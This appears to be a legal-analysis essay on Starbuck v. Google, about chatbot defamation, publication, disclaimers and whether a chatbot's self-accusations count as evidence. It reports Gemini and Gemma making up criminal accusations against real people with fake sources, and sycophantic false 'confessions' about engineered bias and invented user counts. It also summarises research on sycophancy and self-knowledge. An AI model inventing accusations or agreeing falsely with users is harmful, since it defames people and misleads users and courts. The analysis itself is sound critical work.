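Developers can test for this failure before they release a model. *Apertus 1.5* (2026), the technical report on a Swiss family of open models, describes a two-step prompt about a nonexistent lawsuit involving a private person. The models almost always rejected the false premise, except in a language with little training text. The report gives no exact rate, and its models are newer than those in Starbuck's case. Still, it shows that a leading question about a lawsuit does not have to produce a false accusation.

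### Why provocation and public exposure can both be real

Even a small error rate can produce a falsehood for one persistent user and also expose many members of the public to falsehoods. Suppose, for illustration, that a model invents an accusation in 2% of its answers to questions about Starbuck, and that each answer is independent of the others. The chance that 100 answers contain no invented accusation is 0.98^100, or about 13%, so a user who asks 100 questions has about an 87% chance of getting at least one. Google could fairly say that this user kept asking until the model failed.

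If 10,000 strangers each asked one question and the error rate were the same, about 200 of them would receive a false accusation without provoking it. Evidence that Starbuck tested the models persistently would not show that the public was safe from the same errors.

The outcome depends heavily on how often ordinary questions produce false accusations. If the rate were 0.01%, only about one of the 10,000 strangers would receive one, and a tester asking 100 ordinary questions would have a 1% chance of finding one. If leading questions still produced them 30% of the time, a tester asking ten would have a 97% chance of getting at least one. Google's account would then be largely right, because the accusations would come almost entirely from the way the tester asked.

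Without the number of attempts, it is impossible to tell from Starbuck's list of 22 statements which of these possibilities is correct. Twenty-two falsehoods would be a failure rate of 73% in 30 answers, but about 1% in 2,000. The true calculation is also more complicated because answers in the same conversation are not independent, so a few conversations that went wrong early could account for many of the statements.

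Outside researchers could estimate the rate for Gemma by asking it the same neutral question in thousands of new conversations. Gemma suits this test because developers can download a fixed copy, but the researchers would need to know which version and settings the original user had. Gemini is harder to test after the fact because Google updates it on its own servers.

### Senator Blackburn's question to Gemma

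A week after Starbuck sued, US Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, raised his case with Google at a hearing. She soon found a similar accusation against herself. On October 30, Blackburn (2025) wrote to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, describing Gemma's response to the question "Has Marsha Blackburn been accused of rape?"

Gemma generated a story about Blackburn's campaign for the Tennessee State Senate, supposedly in 1987. In it, a state trooper alleged that she had pressured him to obtain prescription drugs and that their relationship included non-consensual acts. The output's links to supposed news articles led to error pages or unrelated stories. Blackburn wrote that no such accusation or trooper existed and that her campaign had taken place in 1998.

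This is useful evidence because her letter quotes the whole question, which Starbuck's complaint rarely does. Her question mentions rape but does not assume anyone accused her, and closely resembles the August 21 question about Starbuck. The output also shares features with many of those about Starbuck, including an invented accuser, a wrong date and dead links. But it is a single example from a political critic of Google, and her letter does not give the settings or the number of attempts.

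Google responded the next night by removing Gemma from AI Studio. It said it had seen reports of non-developers asking Gemma factual questions there and had never intended it as a consumer tool, according to a TechCrunch article reprinted in *Google Pulls Gemma from AI Studio* (2025) by Senator Blackburn's office. Developers could still use Gemma through an application programming interface (API), which lets their own software send requests to the model. TechRadar's *Google shutters developer-only Gemma AI model* quotes Google's statement that AI Studio users had to attest that they were developers. If Starbuck used Gemma in AI Studio, that requirement would support Google's charge that he misused a developer tool. He does not say in his complaint where the user accessed Gemma.

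On November 6, Karan Bhatia, Google's vice president of government affairs, answered Blackburn in a letter, according to Axios' *Google responds to Sen. Blackburn in AI "hallucination" clash* (2025). He wrote that the hallucinations were technical problems common to language models and affected users "across the political spectrum". He said problems arise when consumers use small open models like Gemma, which are "not designed to be factual assistants", and when they "enter a misleading premise".

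The last part does not fit Blackburn's question well, which contained no false premise. Bhatia's letter also weakens the idea that such outputs require deliberate misuse. Eleven days before Google accused Starbuck of such misuse, Bhatia, a Google executive, had described ordinary consumers running into the same problem by using the wrong product.

In a second letter on November 19, Blackburn (2025) rejected the distinction between consumer and developer products. She wrote that more than 200 million people had downloaded Gemma and that developers had already built it into hundreds of other applications, so removing it from AI Studio did not contain the problem. A person using one of those applications might never learn that it used Gemma.

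She also reported that Gemini did not invent criminal allegations when given the same question. In her view, this proved that Google knew how to prevent the problem and had released Gemma without the necessary safeguards. The comparison suggests that such errors can be avoided, but it proves less than she claims, because Gemini is a larger model and Google may have corrected its answers about her after her first letter. Her result also helps Google somewhat in Starbuck's case, because it is consistent with the company's claim that its main consumer model was more reliable. Starbuck would answer that six of his 22 statements came from Gemini.

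The distinction between the two kinds of product is most persuasive as an explanation of why Gemma made more errors. Its strength as a defense depends on who was actually using Gemma and what Google told them. A warning to developers does little to protect the person named in a false accusation, who never agreed to any terms of use.

### What provocation would change in law

The *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential summary of American law on civil wrongs, treats a person's consent to a defamatory publication as a complete defense, with limited exceptions. Lawyers call a statement that the plaintiff procured invited defamation. In a typical case, a dismissed employee suspects that a former boss is giving bad references and has a friend call to ask for a reference. The rule stops people from creating their own grounds for a lawsuit.

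Under the Restatement, it can be enough that the plaintiff has reason to know the other side's statement may be defamatory, even if he does not know exactly what they will say. That could help Google, because by August 14 Starbuck's lawyers had twice complained that its models were defaming him. If he then asked the models for more, Google can argue that he knew what kind of answer to expect.

The Restatement also makes an exception for honest inquiry, so people who have been defamed may investigate what someone is saying about them without losing the right to sue when the speaker repeats it. Starbuck could argue that the questions were meant to find out whether Google had acted on his lawyers' letters. A plain request for a biography would fit that explanation better than a long series of questions about his supposed victims, particularly questions asked after Gemma had retracted the accusation.

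The exception would not help with an output that only Starbuck saw, because a statement made solely to the person it concerns is not published. Consent matters more if a friend, colleague or lawyer typed the question. Google could argue that Starbuck invited the answers if the unidentified third party of August 15 was acting for him, but if that person was acting independently, even the most leading question would not amount to Starbuck's consent.

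A court would have to consider these points separately for each statement. Proof that Starbuck elicited one answer would not show that he elicited the other 21, or that he invited any answer a stranger received. Provocation could also bear on what Google knew, because Google might have known that a determined tester could produce a falsehood without knowing that ordinary users were receiving it.

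Adams did not rule on consent or invited defamation. She discussed manipulation only for two outputs about Google AI itself. One gave the number of people who had received false information about Starbuck, and the other was an alleged admission of political bias. Google asked her to disregard the bias output, arguing that manipulative prompts had produced it. She refused because assuming the inputs were faulty would have meant drawing an inference in Google's favor.

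She took the same approach to the 22 statements. She acknowledged that Starbuck might have been the only person to receive them, but the pleading rules required her to infer that others had too. That inference did not establish that anyone had asked fair questions.

Discovery should provide better evidence. Google may have logs showing the prompts, accounts, model versions and settings, and Starbuck's side should have copies of the conversations it quotes. But if someone ran Gemma on their own computer, Google would probably have no log of the exchange, and the user's saved conversation might be the only record.

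## Did anyone else receive the statements, and must they have believed them?

Starbuck alleges that other people received false accusations about him from Google's models, but he has not named any of them. Judge Adams found his allegations sufficient for now. She also held that Delaware law does not require a recipient to have believed a defamatory statement. To win, though, Starbuck must prove that someone else received the statements he is suing over, and his lawyer has conceded that two of the alleged recipients may be hard to identify.

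Defamation law protects a person's reputation, and a false accusation that reaches only that person cannot change what others think of him. The law therefore requires publication to a third party. According to *Defamation in the AI Era* (2026), a memorandum by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, delivering a chatbot's answer to a single user may be enough if a court treats the AI company as the speaker.

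Publication is usually easy to prove in a suit against a newspaper. In *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC*, Adams cites *Fernandez v. RentGrow* (2024), in which a federal appeals court noted that courts presume publication when an article appears in a circulated periodical. Unlike a newspaper, whose copies all contain the same words, a chatbot composes a new answer for each user, so an output that Starbuck saved does not show what the next user received. For each of the 22 statements, he needs evidence that someone else read it or a good reason to infer that someone did.

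### The alleged recipients

The clearest allegation that an outsider received one of the 22 statements concerns August 15, 2025. According to Starbuck, Gemma answered a third party's queries that day with accusations of abuse, including some from a first wife who does not exist. If that person was acting independently, this would establish publication of at least one statement, because the person who typed the questions also received the answers. A second listed statement, about the January 6 riot, has the same date, but the complaint does not make clear who prompted it. It also does not include the third party's reason for asking or any connection to Starbuck. Adams does not mention this person when she discusses publication, although the allegation is more specific than some of those she relies on.

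Starbuck also describes a woman who approached him in 2025 with what she called an "embarrassing question" and asked whether "all those women" had really accused him. She said her mothers' group had been discussing whether to support his business causes when one member pulled up a biography from Google AI that mentioned assault allegations. Starbuck told her the allegations were false and used his phone to show her that other companies' chatbots did not produce them.

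If her account is accurate, it may be his most useful evidence of publication. It involves an apparently ordinary user with a practical reason to look him up, so Google could not easily attribute the output to deliberate misuse. Quinn Emanuel writes that the group relied on the AI-generated content, but the complaint makes a weaker claim because it omits what the group decided. It also omits the wording of the biography and the name of the Google product.

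The conversation may also have happened before any of the statements Starbuck is suing over. The complaint, filed in October, dates it to "earlier this year", and the first of the 22 statements is from August 14. If the conversation came before then, it would help show that Google's models produced accusations for strangers, but it would not prove publication of any of the 22 statements. The woman may also never have seen the biography herself. If so, Starbuck would need to find the group member who looked him up, and preferably a saved copy of what she read.

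On another occasion, Starbuck says, a stranger accused him of taking part in the January 6 riot and gave Google AI as the source. The stranger is the only individual the complaint describes as believing an accusation. Four of the 22 statements concern January 6, but the complaint doesn't give the date of the conversation or the text the man had read. Meta's chatbot had produced the same accusation, and news reports repeated it when Starbuck sued Meta, so Google's lawyers could reasonably ask whether the man was sure which company's product he had used.

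The complaint contains much less about Starbuck's children and colleagues. It alleges that Gemma published the false statements to them, but does not specify which statements they read or how they came to see them. If a colleague looked him up independently, Google's model delivered the accusation to a third party, but if Starbuck showed the colleague an answer on his own screen, Google could reply that he had passed it on himself. His children would presumably know that he had no ex-wife, which would limit how much at least some of the accusations affected their opinion of him.

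By far the largest group is the 2,843,917 unique users who, according to a Gemini output, had received false and defamatory information about Starbuck. Google disputes the figure. Even if it is correct, the false information those users received may not have included any of the 22 statements. The figure also refers to Gemini's answers, whereas Gemma produced at least 14 of the 22.

The complaint's introduction presents the figure as current on October 22, the day Starbuck sued, but the narrative places it among Gemini's outputs of September 9. A count from September 9 could not include anyone who received the four statements dated October.

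### Why Starbuck did not have to name anyone yet

Google argued that Starbuck had not identified any recipients. It relied on *Schweitzer v. LCR Capital Partners*, in which the plaintiff had not indicated "even generally" to whom the defendant had made the statement. Adams considered Starbuck's complaint different because it identifies groups of recipients and describes how some of them encountered the accusations.

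She also cited cases where courts accepted vaguer descriptions. In *Spanish Tiles v. Hensey* (2005), the Delaware Superior Court let a defamation claim proceed on the allegation that "members of the community" had received the statement. In *Wright v. Pepsi Cola* (2003), a federal court in Delaware accepted a reference to the plaintiff's peers and the community at large, though it found the allegation "less than specific".

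The woman and the stranger each told Starbuck about a false statement from Google AI, and Google cited no case requiring him to name them in his complaint. Adams therefore accepted them as recipients, but only of the statements they received. Starbuck has not matched either conversation to an item on his list.

For the 22 statements as a whole, Adams relied on the 2.8 million figure. If that figure was right, many people other than Starbuck had received something false about him, and she inferred in his favor that some of them had received these 22 statements.

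This inference would be weak at a later stage, because Gemini's users, unlike the buyers of a newspaper, may have asked different questions and received different answers. Adams objected that Google's approach would force victims of mass publication to describe how thousands or millions of people came to read a statement. That would be unfair to a plaintiff who cannot see Google's records, but the comparison with mass publication holds only if many users received substantially the same accusation.

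Adams acknowledged in a footnote that Starbuck may have trouble proving that third parties received the statements. At oral argument, Starbuck's lawyer, Krista Baughman, said that Google would have to ask for the names of the two unidentified people and that they would have to give depositions, which are interviews under oath before trial. She then conceded that this was "probably our problem at that stage". Adams called the difficulty potentially significant but left it for discovery.

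If Google kept logs, they might settle the question better than either witness could. They could show whether accounts unconnected with Starbuck received accusations against him between August 14 and October 17, and how those accusations were worded. The parties might still disagree about whether these match the statements in the complaint. The complaint gives a date for each of the 22 statements, so Google could argue that a similar accusation sent to a stranger on a different day is a separate statement. Starbuck might then have to amend his complaint to include it.

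### *Walters v. OpenAI*

Google's main precedent from another AI case was *Walters v. OpenAI*, which a Georgia trial court decided in OpenAI's favor on May 19, 2025. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats Defamation Lawsuit Over ChatGPT Hallucination* (2025) described it as apparently the first lawsuit to allege that a chatbot had produced defamatory content. Google's law firm, Wilson Sonsini, had won the case for OpenAI and announced the victory three days after the ruling (Wilson Sonsini, 2025).

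The plaintiff, Mark Walters, hosts two nationally syndicated radio programs about gun rights. The ChatGPT user, Frederick Riehl, edited a gun-rights news site and had been friends with Walters for more than a decade. Riehl also sat on the board of the Second Amendment Foundation (SAF), a gun-rights group. On May 3, 2023, SAF sued Washington State's attorney general, Robert Ferguson, and Riehl received a press release with a link to the complaint.

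OpenAI's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2024) reconstructs what happened next from the chat logs and Riehl's deposition. It is one side's account, but it quotes the records closely. Riehl first pasted sections of SAF's complaint into ChatGPT and received an accurate summary. He then started a new conversation, pasted only the complaint's web address, and asked for a list of the accusations. His version of ChatGPT had no internet access, and it first answered that it could not read or retrieve documents.

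Riehl entered the address again with no other text. This time ChatGPT produced a summary of an invented case in which SAF's unnamed treasurer and chief financial officer had embezzled money. Riehl entered the address a third time and asked, "can you read this". ChatGPT answered yes and now identified the defendant as Mark Walters. When Riehl asked for the paragraph about Walters, ChatGPT generated one.

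Riehl knew that Walters had never held either job. He searched for reports of the embezzlement and found none, and he found that the case number in ChatGPT's summary belonged to an unrelated case. ChatGPT also gave September 2021 as its knowledge cutoff, about 20 months before SAF sued. Riehl then called the head of SAF, Alan Gottlieb, who told him the story was made up. According to *Walters v. OpenAI LLC* (2025), a summary of the ruling by the law firm Loeb & Loeb, Riehl knew within an hour and a half that the output was untrue.

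He never published the accusation. The next day, he and Walters both entered the same prompts again, but ChatGPT did not repeat the mistake. Walters sued a month later without first asking OpenAI for a correction.

OpenAI had warned Riehl in several places that ChatGPT could make errors. It advised users in its terms of use to check the accuracy of outputs, told them at sign-up or login that ChatGPT might generate incorrect information, and warned below the text box that it "may produce inaccurate information about people, places, or facts". Riehl had also received what he called "flat-out fictional" answers before.

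Judge Tracie Cason granted OpenAI summary judgment on three independent grounds, the first being that the output had no defamatory meaning. Under Georgia law, a reader must reasonably be able to understand the statement as describing actual facts about the plaintiff. Cason considered a reasonable reader in Riehl's position, who had the real complaint, had seen ChatGPT's message that it could not open the link, and had received the warnings. The test also allowed the reader "time for reflection", as Quinn Emanuel notes, so a brief initial suspicion would not be enough. Cason concluded that such a reader would not have accepted the output as fact without trying to verify it, and that Riehl had not believed it.

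Riehl's state of mind was somewhat less clear than this suggests, because he testified that he had at one point suspected ChatGPT was describing another lawsuit against Walters that it had found in files not publicly available online. OpenAI acknowledges this testimony in a footnote but responds that no reasonable user could have read the output that way. Someone who had never met Walters and could not telephone Gottlieb might have suspected this for longer.

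Cason's second ground was that Walters had not shown fault. Walters had argued that OpenAI was negligent because it released ChatGPT knowing that it could hallucinate. Cason rejected this argument because it would make a developer liable for any mistaken output, however careful the developer had been, according to her opinion as quoted in the law professor Eric Goldman's *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*. That would be strict liability, whereas negligence depends on what a reasonably careful publisher would do. Walters offered no evidence of what such a publisher would have done differently, and he did not rebut the OpenAI expert who described the company's efforts to reduce errors as industry-leading. Cason also found that Walters was a public figure and that OpenAI had not acted with actual malice.

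The third ground was damages. Walters admitted in his deposition that the output had not harmed him, so he could not recover compensation for actual or presumed harm. He also could not recover punitive damages, because he had never made the retraction request that Georgia law requires.

Goldman thought the lawsuit was so weak that courts could learn only a limited amount from its failure. Quinn Emanuel similarly notes that it does not settle what happens when users do not know that a statement is a hallucination. The members of the mothers' group in Starbuck's case might have been such users. They apparently had no document to compare with the biography, and one of them took the accusations seriously enough to ask Starbuck about them.

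### Whether a recipient has to believe the accusation

Google presented *Walters* as setting a two-part test. The objective part is whether the context would lead a reasonable reader to take the statement as fact, and the subjective part is whether the actual recipient believed it. Google relied on the subjective part when it objected that Starbuck had not named anyone who was misled.

Adams rejected that requirement because it is not part of Delaware law. She relied on *Feldman v. Marks* (2024), in which the Delaware Superior Court held that a plaintiff need only prove that a third party "would understand" the statement's defamatory nature. Someone who reads that several women have accused a man of assault can understand how serious the accusation is without deciding whether it is true. Google did not argue that Tennessee law differs on this point.

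The woman from the mothers' group asked Starbuck whether the accusations were true, so she may not have believed them. On Google's reading of *Walters*, her doubt could defeat his claim over the biography, but in Delaware it does not. The Delaware rule makes sense because an accusation can damage a person's reputation even among people who are unsure whether it is true. A group choosing whom to support might avoid a man with an unresolved accusation against him rather than investigate it. Belief could still affect how much harm Starbuck can prove.

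Adams added that some recipients may have believed the outputs. In her view, the two individuals asked for confirmation because they had not immediately dismissed the accusations. The complaint supports this for the woman, but it does not mention the stranger asking for confirmation. It says he already believed that Starbuck had taken part in the riot.

Adams did not reject the objective part of the test, but she held that *Walters* did not help Google at this stage because Cason had applied the test to detailed evidence about what Riehl knew and saw. If plaintiffs had to put such details in a complaint, she wrote, they would effectively have to conduct discovery before discovery began.

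The earlier history of *Walters* supports her. OpenAI had also tried to have that case dismissed at the start. According to Haynes Boone's *Defamation in the AI Age*, OpenAI argued that Riehl did not and could not understand the output as defamatory, that the output was not a publication, and that Walters could not show actual malice. The court heard argument in December 2023 and denied the motion the next month. The Gwinnett County Superior Court's *Order Denying Defendant's Motion to Dismiss Plaintiff's Amended Complaint* gives no reasons, so it offers little guidance on the law. But Walters survived a motion to dismiss, as Starbuck now has, and still lost about 16 months later, after discovery.

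Google can raise *Walters* again if it asks for summary judgment. A Georgia trial court's decision does not bind a Delaware judge, but Cason's reasoning could persuade one if the evidence were similar. Google's best witness would be someone like Riehl, who had read the warnings, had access to the facts and quickly recognized the error. If Starbuck produces a recipient who knew little about chatbots and had no easy way to check the answer, *Walters* will be much less useful to Google.

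### What accuracy warnings can do

Google also argued that its warnings about accuracy would prevent any reasonable person from relying on the outputs. The complaint does not mention warnings, so Google asked Adams to take judicial notice of them, which means accepting their contents without the usual proof. Courts do this for facts that nobody can reasonably dispute.

Adams refused because even undisputed proof that Google had written a warning would not show which warning, if any, had appeared to the people who received accusations about Starbuck. She did not know how prominent the warning was at the time, what it said, or how Google presented it to users asking about him. In *Walters*, by contrast, the court had evidence of what Riehl saw, including screenshots of his conversation.

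This gap matters because someone using the Gemini app, a developer testing Gemma in AI Studio and a customer using another company's application built on Gemma may each see different warnings. The other company's application might display no warning from Google at all.

Courts have sometimes given considerable weight to cautionary language. OpenAI cited *Pace v. Baker-White* (2020), where a federal court in Pennsylvania found that hedges such as "we believe" helped keep a statement from being defamatory. It also cited *Eros International v. Mangrove Partners* (2021), where a New York appeals court held that a statement was not actionable because it carried a disclaimer about the accuracy of the information reported. The New York decision is closer to Google's position, because a chatbot's standard warning applies to every answer without identifying the doubtful ones.

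The Volokh Conspiracy makes the opposing case with an imaginary gossip newspaper called the Daily Tattler. Sensible readers would distrust it, but some readers trust it anyway, and a person it defames can sue the paper over what they believe. The blog also quotes a warning that hallucinations can become more dangerous as models improve, because users who get accurate answers on familiar subjects learn to trust the model on others. The blog recognizes that the comparison has limits, since the legal standard is still how a reasonable reader would understand a statement, and publishers are not responsible for every unwise reaction.

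Starbuck argues that people use chatbots because they assume the answers are true, and that the products would be worthless if users had to verify each piece of information. This overstates the case, because a tool can be useful without being reliable. Riehl used ChatGPT for first drafts of articles even though he knew it made mistakes. Google's position is also difficult because, as Goldman points out, there would be little left to litigate in such cases if general disclaimers were enough to defeat liability. Quinn Emanuel suggests that courts may not go that far, because companies increasingly market AI tools as powerful and accurate research assistants.

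A warning about a particular answer is more informative than a general one. Riehl received a message that ChatGPT could not open the document he wanted summarized, which was a good reason to distrust the summary that followed. When a user asked Gemma on August 21 whether anyone had accused Starbuck of sexual assault, the output called for "extreme caution and sensitivity" but presented an invented accusation as based on public reports. It also listed supposed news articles with links, which could make a general warning elsewhere on the screen less persuasive. Google can answer that a reasonable person would have clicked at least one link, and found no such article, before believing something so serious.

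## Can a chatbot's statements about itself be used against its maker?

Starbuck can rely on such statements for now, but they are unlikely to carry much weight at trial unless Google's own records support them. He quotes Gemini outputs that give a figure for how many people it had misinformed about him and attribute the falsehoods to a political bias built in by Google. Judge Adams accepted both as allegations because she could not rule out that they were true. However, a language model ordinarily has no access to either kind of fact, and tests of models' self-knowledge have found it patchy.

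### The user count and the bias output

Both outputs date from September 9, 2025, the same day Gemini generated accusations attributed to four women in the music industry. The complaint in *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC* attributes the outputs to "a user prompt" that it does not quote. Gemini's text described a "specific and dangerous tendency to fabricate information" about Starbuck and raised the possibility of shutting Gemini down, temporarily or permanently. It then called the problem a "deliberate, engineered bias" meant to damage people "with whom Google executives disagree politically", rather than a bug or a hallucination.

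Gemini also put the number of people who had received false and defamatory information about Starbuck at "approximately 2,843,917 unique users", an oddly precise figure for an estimate. According to the same text, Gemini had tried to flag the problem to Google, which had refused to fix it. A later output gave Google's motive as silencing a critic of its "censorship policies" and discouraging others from speaking out.

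Starbuck calls these outputs admissions. He uses the user count to support his claim that other people received the falsehoods, and the bias output to support his claim of actual malice. He also quotes Gemma's opinion that Google would probably be legally responsible for the model's statements, but that opinion adds nothing because the court decides what the law is.

The complaint gives a reason for caution about such statements. In December 2023, Starbuck asked Bard whether it had ever lied about him. The answer included a list of falsehoods and a statement that Google had acknowledged the error and apologized to him. Starbuck says Google never did so, yet he is asking the court to believe Gemini's account of Google's conduct.

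### Google's objection and the judge's answer

Google made a similar argument about the user count, saying that Starbuck asks the court to believe what the AI generated about its users even though most of his complaint describes an AI that routinely misrepresents the truth about him. Google also asked Adams to disregard the bias output, which it attributed to manipulative prompts.

In her opinion in *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC*, Adams replied that Google was essentially asking her to infer that the AI never told the truth. She could not do that, because at this stage she has to draw inferences in Starbuck's favor. She then set out what would have to be possible for each output to be accurate:

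| | User count | Engineered bias |
|---|---|---|
| Ability | Google AI tracks the users to whom it provides information | Google AI can review and understand its own programming and design |
| Knowledge | It correctly identified how often it had provided fabrications | It therefore knows that Google deliberately engineered it to defame people such as Starbuck |
| Report | It produced the figure without improper manipulation by Starbuck | It accurately reported the design to the person who prompted it |

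On the user count, she wrote that she had no definitive information about Google AI's capabilities, so all three conditions were at least possible. The allegation was not "so totally incredible" that she could disregard it.

She reasoned the same way about the bias output, describing Google AI as a tool whose exact capabilities not everyone yet understands. She added that if the output was right, Google had acted deliberately as well as recklessly. She called the theory sensational but would not dismiss it before discovery, and said the court could revisit it once the parties knew how the output came about.

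Adams restated Google's objection as the stronger claim that its AI never produces a true statement, which made the objection easier to reject. The objection required only that there was no good reason to believe this particular statement. Even showing that would probably not have been enough under Delaware's test, which required Google to show that the outputs could not be true. That would have required evidence about how Gemini works, and a judge does not weigh evidence on a motion to dismiss.

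The test also doesn't limit how many unlikely conditions a plaintiff can combine. If each of the three conditions independently had a 10% chance of being true, the chance of all three being true would be only one in a thousand, but it would still be possible.

Starbuck's position is not in itself contradictory. A habitual liar can make a truthful confession, and people often believe confessions because few of us invent facts that will get us into trouble. But Gemini has no money or reputation to lose, so the usual reason for believing a confession does not apply.

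On the day Starbuck sued, The Volokh Conspiracy called the admissions "red herrings". In its view, what Google's AI generates about the facts or the law is not evidence of what the facts or the law are. The post also noted that actual malice concerns the state of mind of Google as a company, not of its AI. Stevens, by contrast, repeats the user count in his Mind Matters commentary as something Google's AI "admits". He does not ask how the AI could have obtained the number, even though he ends the article by calling chatbots "confirmed lying machines".

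Calvert asks in his subtitle what happens when a chatbot "allegedly rats out its maker", which compares the chatbot to an informant inside the company. Informants are useful because they have seen or heard things that outsiders have not, so the usefulness of Gemini's statements depends largely on what information it had.

### What information Gemini had

A deployed language model produces its answers from its weights, which are numerical settings fixed during training, and its context, which is the text it is processing at that moment. The context includes the developer's standing instructions, the conversation so far, and anything returned by a connected tool such as a search engine.

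The user count cannot have come from the model's weights, because training ends before the public starts using the model. One user's conversation also does not normally appear in the context of another's. Google may keep logs of users' conversations, but Gemini could consult them only if Google had given it a tool to do so.

Even with such a tool, producing the count would have required finding every conversation that mentioned Starbuck, deciding which answers were false and defamatory, and working out which accounts belonged to the same person. The complaint does not describe Gemini doing any of this.

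The size of the number is another reason to doubt it. The complaint says Google's chief executive put the Gemini app's monthly users at more than 400 million in May 2025. The figure of 2,843,917 would be about one in 140 of those users, which seems very high for questions about a single activist. The comparison is rough, because the output did not specify a period and more people would have used Gemini over its lifetime than in a single month.

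A model can make up a seven-digit number the same way it makes up a birthday, by generating one likely piece at a time. Asking for the figure again in several new conversations would have been a simple check. A count from a database would have stayed the same or risen slightly, while invented numbers would probably have varied widely.

The bias output raises a different problem. Gemini computes with its weights but does not read them as a record of its design. If Google had trained it to attack conservatives, the training could have changed its behavior and perhaps its descriptions of that behavior. But the reasons for the training would be in people's heads and emails, and Gemini could report them only if someone had put them in its training text or context.

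Gemini could have written the accusation without inside information. Conservatives have publicly accused Google of censorship for years, and such accusations are easy to find online. Gemini's closing line, about "making this disclosure" to expose unethical conduct, is also typical of whistleblower statements. The Washington Times (2025) argued in an editorial that AI conceals the reasoning and sources behind its assertions, which makes it easy to manipulate by accident or design. That is as good a reason not to accept a model's explanation of where its answers came from as it is to take hidden bias seriously.

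Some of the other admissions are more credible. When Gemma wrote "I fabricated that information" on August 14, the earlier accusations were presumably still in its context, so it could accurately retract them without knowing anything about Google. Starbuck can also prove independently that the articles Gemma cited do not exist.

### Why a model tends to agree with an accuser

Chatbots often give in when a user accuses them of something. Developers train them partly on people's ratings of their answers, and people tend to like answers that agree with them. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma et al., 2023) found that Claude 1.3, an early Anthropic model, wrongly admitted to mistakes on 98% of the questions when a user simply expressed doubt about its answer.

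Newer models are less extreme, but the tendency persists. In *SycEval* (2025), Fanous and colleagues asked three models, including Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, mathematical and medical questions and then disputed their answers. The models changed their answers to fit the objection in about 58% of cases, and Gemini had the highest rate, at about 62%. Most of these changes corrected a wrong answer, but in about 15% of cases a model replaced a correct answer with an incorrect one.

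These questions had known answers. But when a user asks whether Google deliberately made Gemini lie, the model has no reliable information to check the suggestion against, so it may be even more likely to agree. The user does not have to be dishonest or skilled at manipulating AI. Someone who has just read a string of invented rape accusations might well ask, "Why did Google program you to lie about me?", which already assumes the answer that Starbuck received.

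That Privacy Guy's *I asked Google's AI who threatens the world*, a personal blog post, describes a nearly opposite confession. After questioning from the blogger, Google's AI described the overall effect of its answers as "structurally protective of Donald Trump". The blogger warns readers not to trust any of this confession, because a model has no real access to the reasons for its output and will produce whatever admission seems likely to please the user.

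The model probably gave each user the confession that his questions suggested. The two confessions could both be true, since they concern different people and perhaps different versions of the model, but a company that set out to discredit its conservative critics would have little reason to protect Trump.

Starbuck's lawyers could test Gemini's statement about him by telling it that Google had engineered it to defame other people, such as a progressive politician, a little-known dentist and a person who does not exist. If Gemini agreed every time, its statement about Starbuck would be worthless as evidence. If it agreed only about conservatives, that would be worth investigating, although the training text could still explain the difference.

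### Experiments on models' knowledge of themselves

Models have some ability to describe themselves accurately. The result most favorable to Starbuck comes from *Tell Me About Yourself* (2025), in which Betley and colleagues gave models extra training on examples of a behavior without naming it. In one experiment, each example showed the riskier of two options being chosen, and the model afterward described itself as risk-seeking. Another model, trained on computer code with security flaws, generated the statement "The code I write is insecure."

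If Google had trained Gemini on examples that smeared conservatives, Gemini might therefore be able to describe its tendency to do the same. The experiment does not support the rest of the confession, because the models described what they tended to do and could not have learned from their training who had chosen the examples or why. The researchers also knew what the training had been, so they could check the models' descriptions.

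Lindsey (2025), an Anthropic researcher, looked for a more direct kind of self-knowledge in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*. He identified the pattern of internal activity that corresponded to a concept, added it to the model's activity while the model was answering an unrelated question, and asked whether it noticed an injected thought. The best model, Claude Opus 4.1, detected and named the concept only about 20% of the time under the most favorable settings. It hardly ever reported an injected thought when there was none, so the successes were not lucky guesses.

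Developers can train models to be more candid. In *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* (2025), Joglekar and colleagues at OpenAI had a version of GPT-5 follow each answer with a separate report on whether it had obeyed its instructions, and rewarded the report only for honesty. On average, across tests designed to provoke misbehavior, the model broke the rules without confessing in only 4.4% of cases. But its confessions were about an answer it had just written, with the instructions and its own reasoning still in its context, while Gemini's were about millions of other conversations and the motives of executives.

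*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (Song, Hu and Mahowald, 2025) reports less encouraging results from 21 open models. The researchers asked each model which sentences were grammatical, then compared its answers with the probabilities it assigned to those sentences. If a model had special access to its own workings, its answers should have matched its own probabilities better than they matched a similar model's. The researchers found no evidence that they did.

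Anthropic's study of Claude 3.5 Haiku found that the model gave a false account of its own arithmetic. When asked how it had added 36 and 59, the model described the method taught in schools, adding the last digits and carrying the one. Internally, it had used two parallel calculations, one for the approximate size of the answer and the other for its last digit. It seems to have learned the explanation from people's writing and learned how to do the calculation separately.

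None of these experiments tested the version of Gemini that Starbuck quotes, so they cannot prove that its bias output was false. They show that models describe themselves best when the task is narrow and researchers can check the result. The bias output was a broad claim about other people's intentions. The question that prompted it is unknown, and the complaint gives no sign that anyone tried to reproduce it.

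### How the outputs might be treated at trial

The first obstacle at trial would be the rule against hearsay, which generally keeps out statements made outside court when a party offers them to prove that what they assert is true. The 22 statements avoid this problem because Starbuck says they are false and needs to prove only that Google's models produced them. But he wants a jury to believe the user count and the bias output, so the rule could keep them out.

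Starbuck could argue that the chatbot's statements about itself are not hearsay because no person made them. Delaware's rules of evidence, like the federal ones, define a statement as something a person asserts. In *United States v. Lizarraga-Tirado* (2015), a federal appeals court applied the same idea to a Google Earth image on which the software had marked a location and its coordinates. The court held that a marker the program placed automatically was not hearsay. It said that concerns about machine error fall under the rule on authentication, which can require evidence that a process produces accurate results.

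That requirement would be hard for Starbuck to meet. Anyone can compare a set of coordinates with a map, but to show that Gemini's count of users was accurate, an expert would have to explain how Gemini obtained it. An expert with access to Google's logs could count the users directly.

Starbuck could also present the outputs as Google's own statements. The hearsay rule does not bar using a party's own statements against it, or those its employees make about their work. Courts generally admit such statements even if the speaker had no firsthand knowledge, on the theory that the party can testify to explain them. This would help Starbuck a great deal, because Gemini's lack of knowledge would no longer be a reason to exclude the outputs.

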